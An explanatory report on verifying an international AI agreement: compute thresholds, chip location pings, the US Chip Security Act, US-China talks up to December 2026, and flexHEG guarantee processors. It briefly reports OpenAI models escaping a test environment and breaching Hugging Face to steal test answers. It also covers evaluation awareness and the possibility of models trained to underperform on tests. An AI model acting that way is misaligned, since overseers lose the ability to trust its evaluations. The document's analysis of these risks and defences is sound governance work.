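# Safety measures an international AI agreement could require: chip mechanisms, adversarial testing and interpretability

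## What an agreement must specify and where diplomacy stands

In an international agreement on AI safety, states would promise one another to limit, test or monitor the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and officials have proposed several measures it could require. AI chips could carry features that report on their use or restrict it. Companies could have to attack their own models before release to find out what harm the models can do, or admit experts who study what happens inside a model during training. As of 5 December 2026, no binding international agreement contains any of these measures. Some exist in national or European law, and others only as technical designs. Because the states that would have to rely on these measures are rivals, outsiders need a way to check that each one is being followed.

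### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Developers train these models on AI chips (also called accelerators), processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres and often state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the amount of calculation they supply.

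In training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, compares the model's output with the correct output, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Further rounds of training use rewards to reinforce good answers and completed tasks. Engineers measure the total computation in a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The numbers that training produces, called weights, make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it.

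Developers test the model during training and again afterwards. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model fail or do harm. A known weakness of this testing is that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Testers can also read the written reasoning (a "chain of thought") that many models produce on the way to an answer. With interpretability methods, they try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity. Finally, the company releases the model, either as an online service, with the weights on servers it controls, or by publishing the weights, which it cannot later withdraw.

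A duty can attach at any of these points.

| Stage | Example of a duty | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register each chip and report where it is | Chipmakers, owners, states |
| Training | Give notice of large runs, or stay under a cap | Developers, data-centre operators |
| Weights | Protect them from theft | Developers |
| Testing | Attack the model and show outsiders the results | Developers, auditors |
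| Release | Hold back a model that fails; report incidents | Developers |

Outsiders can see some of these stages much better than others. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues for starting with compute. The Board consists of independent scientists, and its views are not the UN's. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute, roughly doubling every six months for the past decade. Large clusters are hard to hide, and their capacity can be counted. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the consent of relatively few players. States can also withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are hard to withhold once somebody has copied them. The Board concedes that the ability to withhold chips makes compute contentious, because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware.

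Duties that begin only at release, on the other hand, come late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a treaty with duties only at release would not have covered it.

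### From a rule to something a rival can check

If two governments signed an article that read "models must be safe", they could argue for years about whether either had complied. There is no agreed test that a model passes only if it is safe, and an inspector would not know what to examine. Examining a model's internals does not yet solve this problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current interpretability techniques inadequate for reliably verifying the inner workings of frontier systems to another party.

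Now suppose the article instead requires notice before any training run above 10^25 FLOP. A figure like this is a compute threshold, a quantity of compute above which a rule applies. The article leaves open whether the model is safe, but it gives the parties something to measure. Four elements need separate drafting:

- Rule: no developer in a party's territory starts a training run above 10^25 FLOP without 30 days' notice.
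- Claim: from January to March, the large data centres in country A ran only the jobs that A reported, and A had no other site capable of such a run.
- Evidence: chip registers, electricity readings, signed records from the machines, inspectors' visits, testimony from employees.
- Response: a request for explanation, then an inspection at short notice, then a halt to chip sales or to the other parties' own obligations.

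Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping a rule. Enforcement means preventing a breach or penalizing one afterward. Negotiators can agree on one without the other, and a pact that provides for detecting breaches but not for responding to them may still be useful, because exposure itself harms the violator.

Rough arithmetic shows why the claim could plausibly be checked. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take one chip 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 290,000 days. Ten thousand H100s would finish in a month, while a hundred would need almost eight years. Anyone trying to cheat quickly would therefore need thousands of chips working together. Ten thousand H100s draw around seven megawatts at full load, before cooling, so buying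 and powering them would leave traces in purchase records and on the electricity grid.

These calculations soon go out of date. Each new generation of chips does more work per chip, and if the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, then in three years they will be 64 times larger than a threshold set at the size of today's largest run. Drafters would need a procedure for updating the threshold and a definition of a training run that settles whether later rounds of training count towards the total. Without that definition, a developer could split one run into several and declare none of them.

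The second half of the claim is harder to verify. Inspectors can examine a declared data centre (a site that a party has reported and opened to checks) to show that it did what its owner reported, but to show that no undeclared site exists, they need a fairly complete account of where the chips went. The Board names smuggling and rented capacity in another jurisdiction as gaps. The claim "no run without notice" might therefore be verifiable, depending mostly on how well the parties can count chips.

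The Board lists several properties that verifiers could check today or in the near future: the amount of compute and its division between training and use, the location of the chips, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed a declared testing procedure. It names four ways to get the evidence: visits by auditors, which require access and some trust; software logs that are difficult to falsify; hardware attestation of past operations; and legal protection for employees who contradict their employer.

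A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its casing that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. These reports usually rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or what it is running. The signature lets a distant verifier detect a forged or altered statement, as long as nobody has extracted the signing key. Many designs add a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs code the processor's owner cannot read or alter, and that can attest to that code. A developer could then supply a secret model and an evaluator a secret set of tests, and both would learn only the result. The Board considers this partly possible with recent chips, but probably not secure against everything a state could attempt.

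Experts disagree about how far to rely on hardware. The Board reports that expert estimates for a mechanism states could use to check one another range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility. It does not settle the question. It says that sophisticated on-chip solutions would take a few years to reach enough of the world's compute, and that an agreement would initially have to rely on other techniques, such as cryptographic logs and self-reporting. In the meantime, checking compliance would depend heavily on self-reporting, which the Board says is no replacement for outside verification.

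A verifier wants to know a data centre's location and capacity, but disclosing them may reveal something of military or commercial value. One of the Board's suggestions is a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. Another is to attach tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips. These would show that a site was in heavy use and in what pattern, but they could not confirm what it was computing.

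### Duties on states and duties on companies

Some of the duties in these examples belong to states and others to companies. Only a state can admit foreign inspectors, keep a national register of chips or control exports. A company runs adversarial tests, hires auditors and preserves training records, since it has the model and the staff.

A treaty, however, binds the states that join it, not their companies, so a foreign government normally cannot enter a company's offices or fine it under the treaty. International law also does not generally treat a private firm's conduct as the conduct of its home state. If an agreement merely listed what "developers" should do, a government could answer every complaint by blaming a private business. The usual remedy is to make states responsible for their companies in the text itself. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for instance, makes states responsible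 for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. An AI agreement would need a similar clause requiring each state to impose the duties on companies by law, check compliance, and answer to the other parties when the law fails.

The reporting model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes combines both layers. A developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute supplier confirms that the notice exists before granting access. The scheme would at first cover only large training runs, and a state could later turn it into a licensing requirement. The Board considers the model technically feasible but does not address whether it is politically feasible. The scheme is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because the developer is then its own supplier and there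 is no independent check unless the state or an inspector takes the supplier's place.

Governments can restrict these firms when they choose to. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of a model. She describes the policy behind these steps as having few rules and little transparency. This is a problem for a treaty because a foreign government could not tell from such a policy what the next company would have to do.

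### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The most important talks are between the United States and China, where several of the leading developers are based, and they have moved only in small steps. After the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, but the United States made no matching announcement at the time, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 24 September, before the next summit in Washington, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

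That summit nevertheless produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the next exchange would happen "by" November, and the Chinese State Council said "in" November. These differences do little harm in a promise to talk, but disagreement over which systems a treaty's central term covers would be serious.

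The channel's obligations are also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was not clear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Without those details, nobody could show that a government had wrongly stayed silent. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

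On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the nearest the talks have come to adversarial testing. Exchanging practices would still let each country decide how to test its models and whether to test them at all.

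Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account gives no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both men favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the phrase meant.

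Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule is clearer than "guardrails", but it is hard to see what evidence one army could give another that a person had made a decision. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding also covers the use of AI in war, but not the training or testing of models.

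Trump told the leaders assembled in Shenzhen that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed, and would not allow, regulation that would control or stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on the White House press pool, reports that he rejected "robust" regulation, while EconoTimes reports that he rejected "global" regulation. On either wording, a treaty with binding checks conflicts with stated US policy.

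Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that orders were few because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China keeps shifting to its own chips, a mechanism built only into American chips will cover a shrinking share of its compute, and an agreement would need Chinese chipmakers to install an equivalent.

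Other governments have gone further in their written commitments. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. "Where appropriate" also lets a signatory decide that testing was not appropriate, so a failure to test would be hard to call a breach.

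Pressure has also come from inside the companies. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems design their own successors. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan, who calls the wording careful and slightly vague, explains that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the developers want a neutral way to verify that everyone is slowing down together. The statement is a request from individuals and does not commit their employers to accept inspection.

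On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot impose one, and the framework would depend on the governments that disagreed in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where pending issues include tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

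## Proving where a chip is: the US Chip Security Act

The simplest hardware requirement is to show where each AI chip is. No treaty includes it, but the US Congress is close to passing an export control bill, the Chip Security Act, that would impose it on American chips sold abroad. US rules keep the most advanced chips out of China, and the bill would help officials find out whether chips approved for another country, such as Malaysia, have stayed there.

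Export controls do little after the first delivery. An approved buyer in a third country can receive servers that someone there then sends on to China, while the paperwork still shows the original address. The controls themselves give officials no way to detect this, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 mechanisms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

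Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that a data-centre company is under US investigation on suspicion of smuggling AI chips into China. The Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify* indicates that the company is Megaspeed, based in Singapore. In a case like this, officials know who bought the chips but cannot be sure where they are now. Martin adds that the US Commerce Department now requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there.

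### How a ping limits the distance

A phone can find its position from satellites. AI chips need a different method, based on the delay of a signal, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (GeoComply sells location checks). The usual name for the method is a ping, and it has four steps:

1. A landmark server, a computer at a known place that the verifier trusts, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
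2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip that replied.
4. The elapsed time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

If a signal travelling at speed v makes the round trip in time t, the distance d between the server and the chip satisfies d ≤ v·t/2, because the signal goes out and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds by fibre. A 4-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore therefore rules out Beijing.

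The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables take detours, and routers and the signing itself add delay. Every millisecond lost this way adds 100 km to the limit. A careful verifier would also allow for someone cheating with a radio link, since radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second. The same 4 milliseconds would then mean 600 km. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell most countries apart, but not to tell which side of a nearby border a data centre is on.

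An owner can make the chip look further away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it and no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, while a slow reply or none at all could mean smuggling, a congested network or a machine switched off for repair. A rule built on pings has to make the owner responsible for producing a fast reply and set a limit on how long a chip may go without replying.

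All of this depends on the key staying in the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip to Beijing but leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer challenges. If the computer has to forward each challenge to the chip, the extra 45 milliseconds reveal that the chip has moved. But if the smuggler has copied the key onto the computer, it can reply at once with a valid signature, wherever the chip is.

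Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture and a trusted execution environment that could run the check. But such environments have a mixed record. Ansari lists several attacks that broke Intel's version, and notes that an attacker can sometimes work out secrets from a processor's power use or timing. If each chip has its own key, an attacker would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. That may not be worth the trouble for a smuggler, but it might be for a government with a good laboratory.

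Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. On this basis, Ansari rates the software version as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering work but no basic research. A version with strong protection against physical tampering still needs research and development.

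### What the bill would require

Rep. Huizenga's office published the original *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on covered chips within 180 days of becoming law. A July 2025 draft on the House website offered alternatives to pings, and the committee version kept them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

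The March text requires a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination. The permitted mechanisms include:

- periodic inspections or stocktaking at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- pings from a trusted landmark server.

The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are ordinary certificates from a business and involve no cryptography. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that Commerce chooses among the mechanisms. ASF and GeoComply expect location verification to become the main technique, but the department could meet its duty without using pings.

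Huizenga offered another version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The table compares it with the two earlier texts. The May and March deadlines come from Rehman's comparison.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Type | Location verification | Commerce chooses | Commerce chooses, and may vary it by region and party |
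| Reports of failed checks and tampering | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, rule within one year | Optional, rule within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

Under the March timetable, stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after the bill becomes law. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

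Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill the racks, or move incriminating equipment out. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice to prevent this. The March text would allow Commerce to do the same but does not require it.

The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), treats a violation as a breach of existing export-control law, so Commerce could use the penalties it already has. Commerce could also choose to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to provide the necessary information. It could waive the requirements altogether if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips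 outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

The bill's prospects improved sharply on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The group includes the Chip Security Act, a measure that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another that would restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 5 December the negotiators had not released the final text, so it is uncertain which version of the chip duty would become law.

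### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

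Foster's account is limited evidence because he supports the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm it. His account and the association's statement may also be compatible. The association represents many companies, some of whose chips may lack the security features of Nvidia's, and "untested" fairly describes a system that nobody has tried against determined smugglers. But Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's version better than the association's.

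In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) to use the tool to verify the location and identity of their chips. It gave no starting date, according to Voltgrid News. Martin reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses data from the servers together with the delay of their communications, which a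 ping also measures.

Running the tool for 100,000 chips shows that a company can collect such data on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would catch cheats. A neocloud that wants more chips from Nvidia has a reason to install the software, while a front company that plans to resell one shipment and disappear does not. The front company's chips would fail to report, and somebody would have to go and look for them.

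In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law opposes the bill on technical grounds. It argues that location methods are brittle and untested at scale, and that an adversary can easily fake those that rely on a device's own report or on the layout of the network. This is a good argument for timing signed replies, which are harder to fake. The Center also argues that any mechanism added for the government may give attackers a new way in. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and that only one commercial phone included. The Clipper chip let the government decrypt users' data, which a ping does not have to do, but badly written code for answering pings could still create a weakness.

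### Why China objects

Beijing denounced the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways into a device that its owner does not control) in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips.

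Nvidia responded within days with a public statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and Nvidia argued that hackers would find and use it. The statement did not rule out location checks that customers know about, which the company now requires of neoclouds.

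The June version of the bill states that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. This prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to install one. It does not prohibit Commerce from seeking one under some other power, and Congress could change the clause later. The wording is therefore weaker than supporters suggest when they say the bill rules out the kill switches and backdoors that China fears. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, says the text explicitly forbids both.

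Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. A buyer in Beijing might reasonably conclude that tracking is the first stage of remote control. Moving from one to the other would also take little technical change. Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot verify its location.

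A Chinese owner has limited means of checking that a chip does nothing more than answer pings. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is open source, so anyone can read its code. But the chip also runs firmware, built-in control software that Nvidia signs, and the owner has to trust a company that must obey US law. Even a ping that works as advertised shows the verifier how many chips a site has and roughly where the site is.

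### Turning an export control into a mutual duty

Under the June text, nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. A treaty acceptable to China would have to cover American data centres on the same terms. Chips made by Huawei and other Chinese companies would also have to respond to pings, and each government would have to let the other see the results.

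A treaty would also require more precise locations. American officials want to know whether a chip is outside China, which a distance limit of a few hundred kilometres will often settle, but treaty partners would want to know whether it is in a declared data centre. An accuracy of 20 miles cannot distinguish a declared site from an undeclared hall in the next town, so pings would have to be combined with seals, cameras or visits. Landmark servers would also have to be close to the declared sites, because long cable routes add delay that a distant verifier cannot safely subtract. Each country would host servers that the other relied on, and both would need protection against someone moving a server or altering its clock.

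Controlling the keys would be harder under a treaty. Under the US bill, Nvidia makes the chips and the US government checks them, and neither has much reason to forge a reply for a smuggler. A government in a treaty might want its own chipmaker to keep copies of the keys, so that it could answer pings for chips it had moved to a secret site. To prevent this, each chip could generate its own key and reveal only the public half, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the factory followed this procedure.

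A treaty would also have to work against states, which have more money and patience than smugglers. Ansari argues that equipment used to monitor states should show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no equipment can be made completely tamper-proof. A failed ping or a broken seal would then trigger an in-person inspection of the chip. The US bill relies on penalties for companies, but a treaty would need to hold states responsible for missing chips and set an agreed deadline for presenting them.

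The bill applies only to chips exported after its rules take effect, so a register that begins in 2027 would miss chips sold earlier. A software method could help include older H100s, which already contain the necessary parts, but owners would have to present them for registration. Rehman argues that Commerce should be required to keep the record of locations and users, which the bill makes optional, because it could later support treaty verification. For that purpose, the record would also need to cover chips inside the United States, and China would need some way to check it.

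Even with a complete record of chip locations, regulators would know little about what the chips are doing. The US government ran into this problem when Chinese companies were renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The chips never left their approved sites, so every one could have passed a location check. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), the November restriction on such rentals requires a US licence for overseas data centres that supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would need about a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

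To learn who is using rented chips, Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and the capacity each one needs before allocating any chips, according to Faisal, who cites a report in The Information. These lists show who is renting the chips, but not whether they are training a model or running an existing one.

A verified count of the chips at a site puts an upper limit on what the site could have computed. Five thousand H100s would need about 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the chips arrived a month ago, the site cannot have completed such a run alone, but it could have contributed to one. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Knowing the upper limit for each site is therefore weak protection against a developer who uses several, unless the chips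 themselves limit or record what they compute.

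## Rules enforced inside the chip: the guarantee processor

The most detailed proposal for chips that record and limit their own computations is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple conceived it and developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned their main reports, published in April 2025. Under an agreement based on flexHEG, chipmakers would attach a small second processor to each advanced AI chip and seal the two in a protective casing. The second processor would keep signed records of what the AI chip computed. It could also block computations that broke agreed rules, which the parties could later change through software updates.

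Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was for chips to check every rule themselves and report to nobody, so governments would not need to know who owned them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, concluded that early versions could not work this way. Some rules depend on things a chip cannot measure, such as a user's intentions. People also could not reasonably trust new hardware without occasional inspections, which require a register of chips and their owners. The current proposal therefore combines rules inside the chip with reports to outsiders.

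### How the parts work together

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip, and it holds a secret key for signing statements about them. Its design would be public, so any government could search it for hidden functions.

In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this arrangement an interlock. An interlock can stop a computation by holding back data. It can also control which chips work together by encrypting outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's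 own.

The interlock also needs evidence that the AI chip carried out its instructions. One method is to repeat a small random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor fast enough to check the work of one of them, about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

The casing, or secure enclosure, protects both processors. If sensors in its walls detect an attempt to open it, a circuit erases the secret keys. A chip without its keys cannot sign records, so its owner would have to explain the missing signatures at the next check. The circuit could also disable the chip permanently. The designers keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

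A system can be designed only for verification, without enforcing any rules. Owners then run whatever they like and supply signed records on request. Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot unlock them early.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Thousands of chips share a large training run, and each performs only a small part of it. To enforce a cap, the guarantee processors need a total that does not count any chip's work twice. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

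1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears any data left from earlier work.
2. Each interlock gives its chip a new session number and sets the chip's FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own log. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
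5. When the finished weights leave the cluster, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log, and the sum of the entries is the total for the run.

The total is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the count for the i-th chip in the log. The log lists chips separately to avoid counting the same work twice. For example, suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. The log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

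A log for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. The total is an upper limit on the work behind the weights, because it includes all the work a listed chip had done by then, even work that didn't affect the weights. Petrie and Aarne mention that the total may leave out work on results that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training data.

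A developer could try to evade the compute cap by stopping just under it, exporting the weights and reloading them as supposed training data, which would reset the count to zero. To guard against this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Alternatively, interlocks could accept data only if its hash has been on record for some months. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP by repeated restarts would take about 30 months.

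These certificates cover only the runs that a developer reports. To rule out a larger run, the owner must show that the certificates for all jobs, plus recorded idle time, add up to everything the site's chips could have computed. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. It works only for chips that inspectors know about.

### Writing a cap and a testing rule

A training cap needs one instruction, which is to block any operation whose result would have a total above the cap. The parties could later change the cap without changing the hardware.

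Splitting the work is harder to prevent. Some models consist of several sub-networks, called experts, each of which handles some of the inputs. A developer could train the experts as separate models, each below the cap, and combine them afterwards. Each guarantee processor would record only a small, legal run. Petrie and colleagues expect that smaller experts would limit the combined model's abilities, and suggest lowering the cap to allow for this kind of splitting. They also suggest that developers tell a regulator what each run is for, so that the regulator can notice a large number of similar runs. Enforcement would then depend partly on developers' reports as well as on the hardware.

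A rule against releasing a model before testing it would combine several functions that the designers describe:

- The weights of any model above a set amount of compute can leave the training chips only in encrypted form.
- Only approved devices, which also have guarantee processors, can decrypt the weights.
- Those devices answer users' requests only if they hold a certificate showing that the required tests ran on exactly these weights and that the scores were acceptable.

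The parties could also require automatic tests at intervals during training and have the guarantee processor halt the run if a test is missing or a score passes a limit. This would cover internal prototypes too, like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

A certificate proves that a test ran but does not show how good the test was. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call protecting against this a very difficult open problem. Adversarial testing by people also cannot be turned into a program that runs on a chip. A rule could instead require a signature from an approved testing body, but the guarantee processor would check only the signature, so the parties would have to trust the testers.

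### Licences, shut-off and limits on links

Other proposals need less new hardware. In offline licensing, a chip works normally only while it has an unexpired licence. A regulator signs the licence, and the owner can load it without an internet connection. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that locks and unlocks processor features in a similar way.

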